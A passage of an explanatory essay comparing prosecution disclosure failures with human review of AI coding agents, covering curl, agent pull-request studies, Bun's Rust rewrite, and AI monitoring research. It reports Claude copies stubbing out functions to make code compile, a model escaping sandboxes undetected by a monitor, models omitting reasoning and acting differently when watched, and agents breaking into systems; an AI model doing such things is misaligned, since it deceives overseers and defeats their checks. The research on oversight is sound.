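Summaries have a similar weakness in that they can leave out what matters, as the schedule entry for the Serco minute did. The summaries in the dashboard experiment helped developers keep up with their agents, but Long and colleagues concluded that people also need easy access to the underlying evidence.

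### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many that employers use for recruitment and police use to assess evidence. An ordinary coding agent will usually fall outside the rule. Makers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

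The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of these systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. A maker would have to test its overseers to know whether they were effective, and planting errors would be an obvious way to do it.

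## Software projects reviewing machine-written code

People can check an agent's work after it finishes instead of approving each action. Software teams already had a procedure for this, because programmers have long checked one another's changes. On GitHub, a website where many teams keep their code, an author who wants to change a program opens a pull request, which shows the lines the change adds and removes. Reviewers comment on it, ask for corrections or approve it, and someone with authority over the project merges it into the main version. The main version does not change until then, so a reviewer has more time to think than someone facing a permission prompt.

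Reviewers look for mistakes, security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. Review also spreads knowledge of the code around the team, as Agarwal, Miller and colleagues point out in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), so more people can repair it later. Many projects also use automated tests, which run the program on prepared inputs and compare the results with the correct answers. A computer can repeat thousands of tests on every change, but somebody has to read each new change.

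This worked well enough while code took longer to write than to read. An agent can now write in minutes a change that takes an hour to review, and the reviewer is often not the person who asked for it.

### The reports sent to curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* that it has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and much else. Outsiders who think they have found a security flaw send the maintainers a private report. In April 2019 curl began paying for reports that proved correct, and over nearly seven years this produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities at a cost of just over $100,000.

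More than 15% of the reports sent to curl's bug bounty used to be right. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, which Stenberg blamed on "AI slop" and on people whom AI had misled in less obvious ways. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* mentions seven reports that arrived within sixteen hours in January 2026. Some of them took a long time to disprove. People lost almost nothing by sending a wrong report and might earn money if it was right, so they had a reason to send in whatever a model produced.

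Stenberg tried several filters, according to the news site LWN. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He also banned people, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. He decided against an entry fee, partly because it would put off some people with real findings. On 31 January 2026 curl stopped paying for reports.

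Reports fell sharply in February, but curl had also moved them from HackerOne, a website that handles security reports, to GitHub, so the money may not have been the only reason. HackerOne's figures also showed no meaningful increase over the previous year in reports to other open-source projects that paid for them, including Ruby and Rails. Paying for reports evidently doesn't always cause a flood, though it probably made curl's worse.

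In March curl went back to HackerOne, still without paying for reports. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI. The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities recovered to about 15% or 16%, according to daily.dev's summary of the post. Ending the payments may have deterred the worst reporters, but AI tools were also improving quickly, and curl's experience doesn't show how much either contributed.

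Better reports made the maintainers busier. By May curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025. If the volume doubles while the confirmed share rises from 5% to 15%, the number of real vulnerabilities rises sixfold. For each one, the team has to write a patch, work out when the flaw first appeared and publish an advisory, whereas a false report needs only a rebuttal. Stenberg was spending almost all his time on security reports, and for the first time his wife voiced concern about his hours. Later in the year he counted 81 vulnerabilities confirmed so far in 2026, nearly as many as the payments had produced in seven years.

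Many other reports were accurate but described ordinary bugs. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reviewed 45 findings from an AI scan of the code. Five were vulnerabilities and 36 were bugs without security consequences. Three were not bugs, and the last was completely wrong, because its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described. Forty-one useful findings out of 45 is a very good result, but a maintainer who had started to trust the scanner might have accepted the last one too.

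Stenberg then announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that curl would ignore all security reports from 1 July until 3 August. Reports had been arriving at more than one a day, so over thirty might have piled up. But Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026* records only seven in the first week after reopening, one of them a confirmed vulnerability of low severity. *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* records the same numbers of reports and confirmed vulnerabilities for a week in April. Perhaps the people with AI tools had used them on other projects instead.

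In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while, but admitted that nobody yet knew whether attackers had gained from it. Another report in 2026 revealed curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023, which was serious enough for Stenberg to bring a release forward by a few weeks. A team that ignored every report for a month could have left a flaw like that open.

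According to Stenberg, curl has asked people since 26 October to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub and to keep only the serious ones private. Reporters now do some of the sorting. They could misjudge a serious flaw and publish it, so anyone in doubt can still report privately.

### A million pull requests

curl's reports came from strangers, but many agent-written changes come from a project's own developers. The largest public collection, AIDev, holds 930,292 agent pull requests from 116,211 projects, according to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026). Researchers mostly study the 33,596 that come from better-known projects, those that more than 100 GitHub users have starred.

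In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of the agents' pull requests. Most of the recorded reviews came only from AI. Their counts imply that a person took a recorded part in reviewing only 16% of the pull requests.

That is alarmingly low, but in projects that had both agent and human pull requests, a person took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' and 31% of the humans'. Agents were apparently most active in projects that recorded little review of any pull requests. In the projects with both kinds, the reviews did differ in content. About a quarter of people's comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 2% on human ones.

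The records don't fully show who read each change. A developer may read a change carefully and merge it without comment. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) also reports that in the crewAI project, 220 of 283 agent pull requests carried a comment from the maintainer's account that began "This review was made by a crew of AI Agents". Counting comments by account would credit these reviews to a person.

Agarwal and colleagues followed projects for longer and found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human pull requests. However, for 40% of the agent pull requests, only the developer who had set the agent to work examined the code. The equivalent figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that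 developer counts as a reviewer or as the author. Neither label fits well, because the developer wants the change to succeed but may be reading the code for the first time.

Agent pull requests are also merged faster. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared 114,134 pull requests in 391 Java projects. The median agent-supported change was 93 lines and took 36 minutes to merge, while the median human change was 52 lines and took almost ten hours. This doesn't show that reviewers read agents' code faster, because a pull request may spend most of that time waiting for someone to open it. Most of the projects were small, and a developer who has just given an agent a task is probably still at the keyboard when it finishes.

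### Reviewers who approve more

People might also check less carefully as they get used to an agent. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 37% in the later half. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% between the earliest tenth of reviews and the latest tenth. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over these months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general.

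Yu and colleagues think the reviewers were probably becoming habituated, especially because those whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But reviewers would also have approved more code and found less to criticise if the code had improved. The agents received updates that year, and the researchers did not measure the quality of the agents' code. They tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of time, which is difficult because reviewers gain experience only as time passes.

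A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), found that reviewers' later comments were about as varied and specific as their earlier ones. This is weak evidence against the idea that they had stopped paying attention. The rise in approvals is also compatible with the improvement that Agarwal and colleagues found, because more pull requests could be getting a human reviewer while each reviewer looks less closely.

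### Acceptance and later repairs

Projects accept most agent pull requests, but the rates vary widely. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8% of pull requests written with Claude Code and 91.0% of those written by humans. The Claude Code sample was 567 pull requests from 157 projects, according to *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026). *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that projects in the AIDev collection merged 43% of pull requests from GitHub's Copilot, but at least 80% of those from OpenAI's Codex in most kinds of task. Across all the agents, projects merged 84% of documentation changes and 55% of changes meant to make a program faster.

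These rates are not a reliable measure of the quality of the agents' work. *Merged, Not Measured* examined changes of the last kind and found that someone other than the author had approved 35% of the agents' changes and 53% of the humans'. Projects merged about 95% of approved changes, whether an agent or a human wrote them. The study also found that when the person operating the agent could merge its changes, as users of Codex and Claude Code often can, projects accepted them as they would a maintainer's own work. A high acceptance rate may therefore mean only that people are accepting changes they asked for.

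The share of merged changes that later need repair is a better measure of quality. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, searched for pull requests that fixed a fault in a particular earlier one within 30 days. People checked a sample of the matches, and an AI model judged the rest. In the first half of 2025, 3.7% of merged agent pull requests needed such a fix, compared with 2.3% of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, though the true ratio could plausibly be between 1.1 and 2.4.

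The difference is fairly small in absolute terms, at about 14 extra repairs per 1,000 merges. But the method counts only faults that somebody noticed and fixed within a month, so if people read the agents' code less carefully, more of its faults may have gone uncounted. Agents may also have done different kinds of work. Today's agents are much better than those of early 2025, and the ratio may have changed considerably.

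### Bun's 11 days

A single agent-written change can also be too large for anyone to read. Bun runs software written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes using Claude to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. He wanted Rust because its compiler, which turns code into a program the computer can run, rejects many of the memory errors that had caused Bun to crash. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was writing about his employer's product.

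The work took 11 days in May 2026. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and the pull request added just over a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours to read them, more than a working year. Sumner therefore put much of his effort into the process that produced the code. He spent three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each Zig pattern into Rust, had Claude write up the answers as a guide, and read it over. He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448.

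Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. One copy translated each piece of code, and at least two others reviewed the translation. The reviewers saw the changed lines but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught some serious errors, including code that would have freed the same memory twice. But copies of the same model may share a misunderstanding, as two of the reviewers in the Serco case did.

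Sumner also had to watch for shortcuts. When he asked for code that would compile, some copies replaced the difficult functions with empty stand-ins. Others wrote long comments justifying their workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph to justify it. The problem stopped within a few hours. This was a much better use of his time than correcting the functions one by one, but it depended on him noticing the shortcuts.

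The most important check was Bun's existing test suite. On one version of Linux, it ran about 60,000 tests, which compared nearly 1.4 million results with the right answers. The tests were written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so they could check the new Bun just as they had the old one. Sumner confirmed that the tests were running and that nobody had removed or skipped any. He merged the code once they all passed on every type of computer that Bun supports.

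He also compared "a lot of" the Zig and Rust code side by side and checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies. He doesn't give an amount or say how he chose what to read, so his reading can't be used to estimate the remaining errors, as a random sample could.

By July the team knew of 19 faults introduced by the translation and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line checked that the program was in the expected state and also added a file to a list. Zig runs such checks in every version of a program, but the Rust equivalent omits them from the version users receive, so the file was never added and a feature for web developers broke. Comparing the Zig and Rust code side by side is a poor way to find such faults because the lines look equivalent.

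Another fault arose because Claude had used 64 as a placeholder where the original had a larger number. This cut the number of filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The fault should have been easier to find, because a comment beside the placeholder described it as a temporary "stand-in" and a search for unfinished work might have found it.

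Nineteen faults is a small number for a million lines, and the new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one. But the count includes only faults found by July, before the first numbered release. Claude Code had been running on the new Bun since 17 June, and Willison (2026) confirmed that his own copy contained it. Sumner wrote that "barely anyone noticed", which is encouraging, though Claude Code probably doesn't use every part of Bun.

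Tests could replace so much reading because a translated program has a clear standard to meet. It should do what the old one did. The same approach worked for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. Chacon reports in *Grit* that agents rewrote it in Rust and that the result passes all of Git's own tests. A new feature has no older version to match, so somebody has to decide what it should do before anyone can test it. If the agent writes both the feature and the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both.

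The Bun team has also used automation to reduce what people must read. Software now feeds unusual inputs to parts of Bun around the clock and passes any failures to Claude, which writes a test and a fix. After 100 billion runs, the process had produced about 15 pull requests, which people review.

### Size and ownership

Smaller changes are generally more likely to be merged and less likely to cause problems. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), a study of agent and human pull requests, cites evidence that projects merge larger changes less often whichever agent wrote them. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) used software to look for quality problems in 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. Some agents seemed to cause more problems than others, but the differences largely disappeared after the researchers allowed for the size of the changes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, within a project,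 a pull request with ten times as many commits (separately saved sets of edits) had about six times the odds of needing a repair. Harder tasks probably need more commits, so splitting up the work would not necessarily prevent the faults.

Splitting up a large change doesn't reduce the total amount of reading either. Bun's million lines would have made nearly 11,000 pull requests of 93 lines each, the median size of an agent-supported change in the Java projects. Each would have been easier to understand, but a reviewer would still have needed more than a year to read them all, and might have missed faults that appeared only when the parts ran together.

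Bun also had an owner who knew the original code and could stop the agents, change their instructions or refuse to merge the result. curl's maintainers knew their code just as well, but they had little control over how much work other people sent them until they stopped accepting it for a month. Many agent pull requests have no such owner. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* reports that, among the rejected agent pull requests researchers have examined by hand, one of the most common reasons for failure was that reviewers abandoned them.

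Agents can do some of the later maintenance. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 70% of the fixes to agents' merged changes came from the same agent and 27% came from people. But somebody still has to decide whether each fix is right. A practitioner quoted by Agarwal and colleagues wrote that "when no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it". Their study did not test this opinion, but it describes a problem that a count of bugs in the first month would not show, because a team may not discover that nobody understands a piece of code until it needs to change it.

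## How the failures compare, and whether they carry over to AI agents

curl's maintainers could see that they were overloaded, because unanswered reports piled up in front of them. In the Serco and Allan prosecutions, nobody in charge knew that the crucial item was missing until the defence pressed for it.

The size of a file is a poor guide to whether the prosecution collapsed. The Balli team had more than four times as many documents as the Serco team and still got its case to a verdict, while Allan's trial collapsed over a single phone. The simplest explanation for the collapses is that there was too much to read, and Osofsky leaned towards it after the Serco trial. Size may still make failure more likely, but none of the inquiries compared how often large and small prosecutions fail.

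### Unaoil

Disclosure can also fail when there is very little to read. The SFO prosecuted Ziad Akle, who worked for Unaoil, for conspiring to bribe an Iraqi official over oil contracts. A jury convicted him in 2020, and he received a five-year prison sentence. The Court of Appeal quashed his convictions in *R v Akle and Bond* (2021) because the SFO had withheld documents about its own dealings with a fixer.

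The fixer was David Tinsley, a former US drug enforcement agent who was helping the Ahsanis. He met Osofsky in September 2018 and suggested to SFO officials that he could deliver guilty pleas from Akle and from Basil Al Jarah, Unaoil's partner in Iraq. He represented neither man, and both had their own lawyers. Al Jarah pleaded guilty in July 2019, and the SFO used his convictions at Akle's trial to prove that a conspiracy had existed. Akle's lawyers tried to have the convictions excluded, arguing that Tinsley had improperly pressured Al Jarah.

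The SFO had the documents that bore on this argument and summarised them in its schedules, but refused to give the defence copies. In July 2021 the Court of Appeal ordered it to hand them over. They came to about 650 pages, which one person could read in two days. The judges saw no "substantial logistical or practical obstacle" to disclosing them. They noted that some of the documents could clearly have embarrassed the SFO, but did not suggest that any official had deliberately covered anything up. They refused a retrial. Two other defendants won separate appeals over the same kind of failure, according to the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2022).

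Some of the summaries were also misleading. An official's note of a call with Tinsley ended "won't charge with other matters", which might record a promise about Al Jarah. But the summary in the schedule was that Tinsley "doesn't want" Al Jarah to face other charges. The judges accepted that this could be an innocent mistake, but nobody outside the SFO could have noticed it without the original note.

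Sir David Calvert-Smith reviewed the case for the Attorney General. He found that the disclosure officer had known nothing of the nature and extent of senior managers' contact with Tinsley until Akle's lawyers applied for the records, 2 Hare Court reports. He also criticised an "unfortunate focus" on how disclosure might affect the director and the SFO. One member of the case team told him they felt "powerless in view of the pressure from above", the Law Gazette reported. The SFO's chief investigator had kept few notes of his conversations with Tinsley. Five days after a request for relevant material, he caused his work phone to lose its text messages, apparently by repeatedly entering the wrong code, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *UK Court of Appeal criticises SFO's "serious failure" to disclose critical material* (2021).

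*2022 Statement on the Serious Fraud Office and the Unaoil Case* (Braverman, 2022) lists resourcing among the review's five themes, along with record-keeping and distrust between the case team and senior managers. Overwork may therefore have contributed, but it cannot explain the refusal to copy 650 pages that the SFO had already found and listed. A company that runs AI agents could be similarly tempted to withhold material, since it may hold the only full record of what the agents did and find some of it embarrassing.

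### What failed in each case

| Case | Material | What hid the problem | Would more readers have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serco | 1.3 to 1.9 million documents | Reviewers opened the minute but left it without the right tag, and the schedule described it badly | Probably not |
| G4S | Several million documents | Searches skipped words next to some punctuation marks, and nobody listed the SFO's own drive properly | With the drive, but not with the searches |
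| London Mining | About 600,000 unopened files | The software never unpacked their containers | No |
| Allan | 57,000 lines from one phone | An officer wrongly said that he had checked it | Yes, and one would probably have been enough |
| Unaoil | About 650 pages | The SFO gave the defence summaries and refused to copy the originals | No |

In most of these cases, volume mattered indirectly. A prosecutor can read 500 documents alone, without search terms or a colleague's tags, but with millions of documents, prosecutors have to rely on filters, other people's judgment and written records. These then failed without anyone noticing, which explains the collapses better than volume alone.

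The disclosure processes in these cases could fail unnoticed because they still produced normal-looking results. The G4S searches returned thousands of documents despite the fault, the Serco schedule had an entry for the minute, and Allan's officer had an answer whenever someone asked about the phone. By contrast, a reviewer who runs out of time leaves a visible pile of unread documents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar danger with AI agents, which it calls oversight saturation. As the agents' activity outgrows what people can review, people start approving it by reflex, and this can go on long before any particular failure gets through.

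*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives volume a more direct role, arguing that review becomes nominal once the material persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle, at least where anyone can submit work with little effort. Its remedy is to limit what comes in. This argument fits curl in 2026 quite well, but not the Serco minute, which three people had time to open. Limiting the flow also requires somebody to decide what to admit. *Flow-by-Flow* acknowledges that an AI system doing this might make the same mistakes that the review is meant to catch, and that people doing it would use up the time that the limit is meant to save.

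The explanation based on filters, delegation and records has its own weakness, because it can fit almost any failure. It does imply that adding readers late will not fix a case if the fault lies in an earlier step. The G4S prosecution is consistent with this, since the SFO brought in many more people in 2022 and still was not ready. But the team would also have missed its deadline if it just had too much work, and to some extent it did. Unaoil is a different kind of exception, because its records and delegation failed without pressure from volume.

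### The arithmetic of a faulty filter

A rough calculation shows how much a hidden fault can matter. Suppose a company's AI agents attempt 10,000 actions a day, of which 5 are harmful. Its staff can examine 500 actions before the agents carry them out, and they recognise 80% of the harmful ones they see. They could choose the 500 at random or use a filter to select the most suspicious.

| How staff choose the 500 actions | Harmful actions they see per day | Harmful actions they catch | Harmful actions that get through |
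|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.25 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| With a filter that has 90% recall | 4.5 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| With the same filter after a fault cuts its recall to 50% | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Even the faulty filter catches ten times as many harmful actions as random checking, so it is still worth using a filter that might develop a fault. But extra readers cannot make up for the fault. If a second person independently examined the same 500 actions, the two would catch 2.4 harmful ones a day. Even perfect readers could catch no more than 2.5, because the filter misses the other 2.5. Repairing the filter would bring the number caught back to 3.6 a day without any additional reading.

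A higher volume of actions does not necessarily lower the share of harmful ones caught. If the agents attempted 20,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful, and the filter kept its 90% recall while still selecting 500, staff would catch 72% of the harmful actions, as before. Twice as many harmful actions would get through, but only because the agents attempted twice as many.

That recall is hard to maintain. At 10,000 actions a day, the filter flags about 5% of the harmless ones, and these make up 99% of what people read. At 20,000, it could flag only about 2.5% of the harmless ones if people are still to read no more than 500 actions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm reviewers when most actions are harmless. It also cites an experiment in which referring only selected cases to people improved detection by about 15% over referring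 everything, with the same rate of false alarms. The paper does not measure how much time maintainers would save or how many faults they would miss.

Staff might look for the fault by reading a sample of 300 discarded actions a day, in addition to the usual 500. With 2.5 harmful actions among the 9,500 discarded, they would find one about every 16 days. By then, the faulty filter would have let through about 25 more harmful actions than a working one. A single find would also be weak evidence of a fault, because staff would find a harmful action about every 79 days even if the filter were working normally.

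The number of harmful actions that staff catch would give an earlier warning. It would fall from about 25 a week to 14, and chance alone would rarely cause such a drop. A manager might become suspicious, or might conclude that the agents had improved. The count is also useful only if the filter worked properly at first. The G4S searches were faulty from the start, so there was no drop to notice. Planting 20 known harmful actions would be a quicker test. If they resemble the real ones, a working filter should flag about 18 and the faulty one about 10.

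These figures depend on generous assumptions. The 80% is the most doubtful, since Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. If the company's staff did no better, they would catch 0.6 harmful actions a day with a working filter, and would find one of the faulty filter's misses in the discard sample only about every three months. Professional reviewers might do better, but they would have to stay alert while reading about 110 harmless actions for every harmful one.

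The calculation also assumes that people do not tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates a reviewer who is perfect for a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each additional one until it reaches 20%. If one person could do 50 reviews before tiring and had to do all 500, they would recognise 31% of the harmful actions on average. With a working filter, the number caught each day would fall from 3.6 to 1.4. Ten people doing 50 reviews each would not tire. In the paper's own simulation, a reviewer with a capacity of 50 let through 39% of dangerous actions when asked about every action. When the system referred only 72% of actions to the reviewer, the system as a whole let through 22%. The percentages depend on how quickly reviewers are assumed to tire.

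Other assumptions are harder to quantify. People may miss the same harmful actions that fool the filter. Some actions do far more damage than others, so a filter that caught four minor ones but missed the deletion of a database would score well. People may also disagree about what counts as harmful, much as disclosure officers disagree about documents. When *Oversight Has a Capacity* had a language model play three kinds of reviewer, the "pragmatic" one rated 87 of 125 actions safe, while the "cautious" one rated only 45 safe.

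### Evidence stays put and agents keep acting

There is little direct evidence on whether lessons from disclosure apply to AI agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most research on human oversight of AI consists of conceptual arguments or controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Whether the lessons apply therefore has to be judged largely by how similar disclosure review is to supervising agents.

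Disclosure review and agent oversight are most similar when somebody examines an agent's records after it has finished. A stored log, like a seized file, is a fixed collection with a few important entries among many unimportant ones. The investigator can search the log badly, describe it badly, or rely on a colleague who did.

Supervising an agent as it works is less like disclosure, because mistakes can be harder to reverse. A prosecutor who corrects a faulty search can still find the missed email years later, but by the time someone corrects a faulty filter, the agent may already have done the damage. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic agent sent a false tip to a real police department. Restoring a backup would not undo either. Wrongful convictions cause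 irreversible harm too. Akle had served more than half of his expected time in custody by the time the Court of Appeal quashed his convictions. But a court can at least free the defendant, whereas there may be no equivalent remedy for leaked personal data.

The most important difference may be that AI oversight lacks an opponent. Defendants have a strong motive to find errors in disclosure, and often have some idea what is missing. Akle had recorded his own conversations with Tinsley, Marshall's solicitors knew which Serco boards kept minutes, and Allan had written some of the messages himself. Someone harmed by an agent may not know that an agent was involved, let alone which log to ask for. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the person overseeing an agent is usually also its user. That person wants the task finished, so they have less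 reason than a defence lawyer to look for errors.

Even in court, an opponent can miss disclosure failures. The G4S defendants could not easily have discovered the punctuation fault, and the known failures provide no information about those that no defendant ever found.

A judge can also stop a prosecution and has no stake in whether it succeeds. Tipples effectively stopped one when she refused the SFO more time. By contrast, the managers who could halt a company's agents usually want the work done. Agents are technically much easier to stop than a prosecution, because a computer can suspend all of them at once, but someone still has to decide to do it.

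Operators of agents have some advantages that prosecutors lack. Software can record every command automatically, whereas Allan's officer and the G4S team left gaps in their records. Operators can also run a corrected filter over old logs and count what the previous one missed, or have an agent repeat a task. The repeat may not match exactly, since *Oversight Has a Capacity* found slightly different results across runs even at the setting meant to remove randomness, though the differences were too small to matter much. Operators can also limit what an agent can do, whereas investigators cannot choose which emails a suspect wrote.

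Restrictions would reduce how much people have to review, which might matter more over time. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising automated systems wears down the skills that supervision requires, because people get less practice at the work. They draw on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation that operators become less prepared to take over as a system does more. They also warn that poor oversight could reinforce itself if developers train later models on the judgments of inattentive overseers. Their article is a position paper, and some of its evidence is preliminary, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. Disclosure reviewers may be less at risk of losing their skills while they still read documents themselves, but the risk may grow as software takes over the first reading.

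Agents also differ from documents in that they, or people attacking them, can exploit the reviewer. In the simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, an attacker hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. A tired reviewer approved it 40% of the time when the system sent most routine actions for human review, but never when it sent about a quarter of them. At the lower rate, the attacker could still eventually succeed by adding more harmless actions.

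### When written reasoning becomes less informative

Logs are most useful if they help people understand why an agent did something. Many AI models write out their reasoning as they work. Developers typically have a second AI model read this text and check the first model's actions, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release. AISI's full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

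The newest models can solve much harder problems without writing down their working, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技. They are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do so over very long texts. Because this part of the research used explicit instructions, it does not measure how often models omit things in ordinary use.

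Monitoring only a model's actions has also become less reliable. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked what they did but not what they wrote. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about one in six of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

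If written reasoning becomes less informative, the effect could resemble the fall in recall from 90% to 50%. The monitor would keep reading and approving, but the reasoning would contain less of what mattered. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, warned that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on. The 25 experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether monitoring actions, with safeguards such as blocking suspicious ones, would be enough to prevent harm. Still, AISI thought existing methods largely worked well for the models of the time.

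Disclosure has no close parallel to this. People committing fraud often avoid putting things in writing, but the emails they have already sent do not become less revealing when investigators get better software. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when monitored. This could make planted tests less reliable for agents than for documents, because an agent that recognises a test might behave well only during the test.

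### Legal ideas in AI oversight

*Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (2026) examines how to oversee AI agents that search and classify documents for American lawsuits. Because the agent uses each answer to decide what to look for next, one wrong classification can affect hundreds of later decisions before the agent produces its final list of privileged documents. Measuring recall and precision at the end would not reveal where the error began. The paper proposes checking the agent at each stage and calling in a lawyer when its uncertainty passes a set level.

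This should catch some errors early, but only if the agent is uncertain when it is wrong. The paper warns that language models write fluent, confident justifications for incorrect legal classifications, so its method depends on measuring uncertainty accurately. The two Serco reviewers would not have asked for help either, because they did not know they had misunderstood their tags.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a "legal interlock", a mechanism that checks an agent's actions against a written mandate and refers some of them to a person. If the person approves an action, the interlock carries out only that action. It records each approval under the approver's name, and too many referrals lead to a second approver or tighter limits on the agent. When two organisations' agents deal with each other, each side's interlock checks the transaction separately and records any disagreement.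 These separate checks might supply a little of the scrutiny that a defence lawyer provides, although both organisations may want the deal to go through.

The paper accepts that it cannot control the quality of a person's judgment. Recording names might make some people more careful and would help investigators afterwards. But such a record can be worthless, as the SFO's backdated monitoring forms were in the Serco case.

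O'Keefe and Winter make the broader legal argument that developers must not gain capability at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI, because accountability depends on that ability. The Unaoil case suggests that people outside the organisation that keeps the records need it too. Akle's lawyers knew from the schedules that the SFO had notes of its conversations with Tinsley, but had to go to the Court of Appeal to read them.

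## Which organisational fixes helped

The SFO accepted all 18 of Altman's recommendations after the Serco trial. Most of the evidence since then is about whether the SFO carried them out, which is much easier to check than whether its staff now miss fewer documents.

### Ten out of eighteen

In November 2022, four months after publishing Altman's review, the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) counted ten of the 18 recommendations as delivered. One of the ten was to pay document reviewers more. The SFO had not raised their pay, because its executive committee had "reluctantly agreed" that it could not find the money without harming other work, but it recorded the recommendation as delivered "insofar as counsel fees have been reviewed". It also counted the recommendation about the units that process digital evidence, because it had reviewed their staffing, although posts were still vacant. It counted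 the recommendation to engage with the defence because managers kept telling staff how important this was.

The SFO may not have had the money to do better on pay. But anyone who read only the total would have overestimated what it had done. In the same month, the G4S case controller was asking for permission to pay his document reviewers more.

By May 2023 the Serious Fraud Office said it was on track to implement every recommendation in full. It was still considering reviewers' pay, and any rise would need Treasury approval.

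### What the inspectors could check

HMCPSI's own assessment, published that month, found real changes. It was based on interviews and five cases examined in late 2022. Four of the five cases had a disclosure strategy document that followed the SFO's rewritten handbook. Heads of division had begun holding meetings to challenge teams on disclosure. The forms for monitoring outside lawyers, which had been backdated in the Serco case, were now on time wherever the inspectors checked. One team had dismissed a disclosure lawyer for poor work and low productivity, which suggests that somebody was acting on the monitoring.

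The inspectors gave their clearest pass to the recommendation on remote working, which they called "met and delivered". They saw progress on most of the others but wanted to revisit them later. The inspection did not cover three of the ten recommendations that the SFO had counted as delivered, including those on engaging with the defence and keeping the disclosure management document accurate.

The 2024 inspection, which compared G4S with Balli, led to six more recommendations. According to HMCPSI, one was to add guidance to the handbook by September 2024 on handling documents about settlements with companies, which the G4S team had disclosed late. Another was to carry out an independent disclosure review of every case after charge.

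In March 2026, HMCPSI (2026) announced that it would examine progress on three of the 2024 recommendations to establish whether the SFO had strengthened and embedded its approach. It published the follow-up on 8 October. Even a positive finding would not show that fewer documents were going missing. A separate inspection that April examined the SFO's use of outside lawyers before charge, which accounted for part of the £7.6 million it spent on outside lawyers in 2024/25. HMCPSI (2026) judged the systems for appointing them effective but recommended more rigorous oversight.

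### Whether the failures stopped

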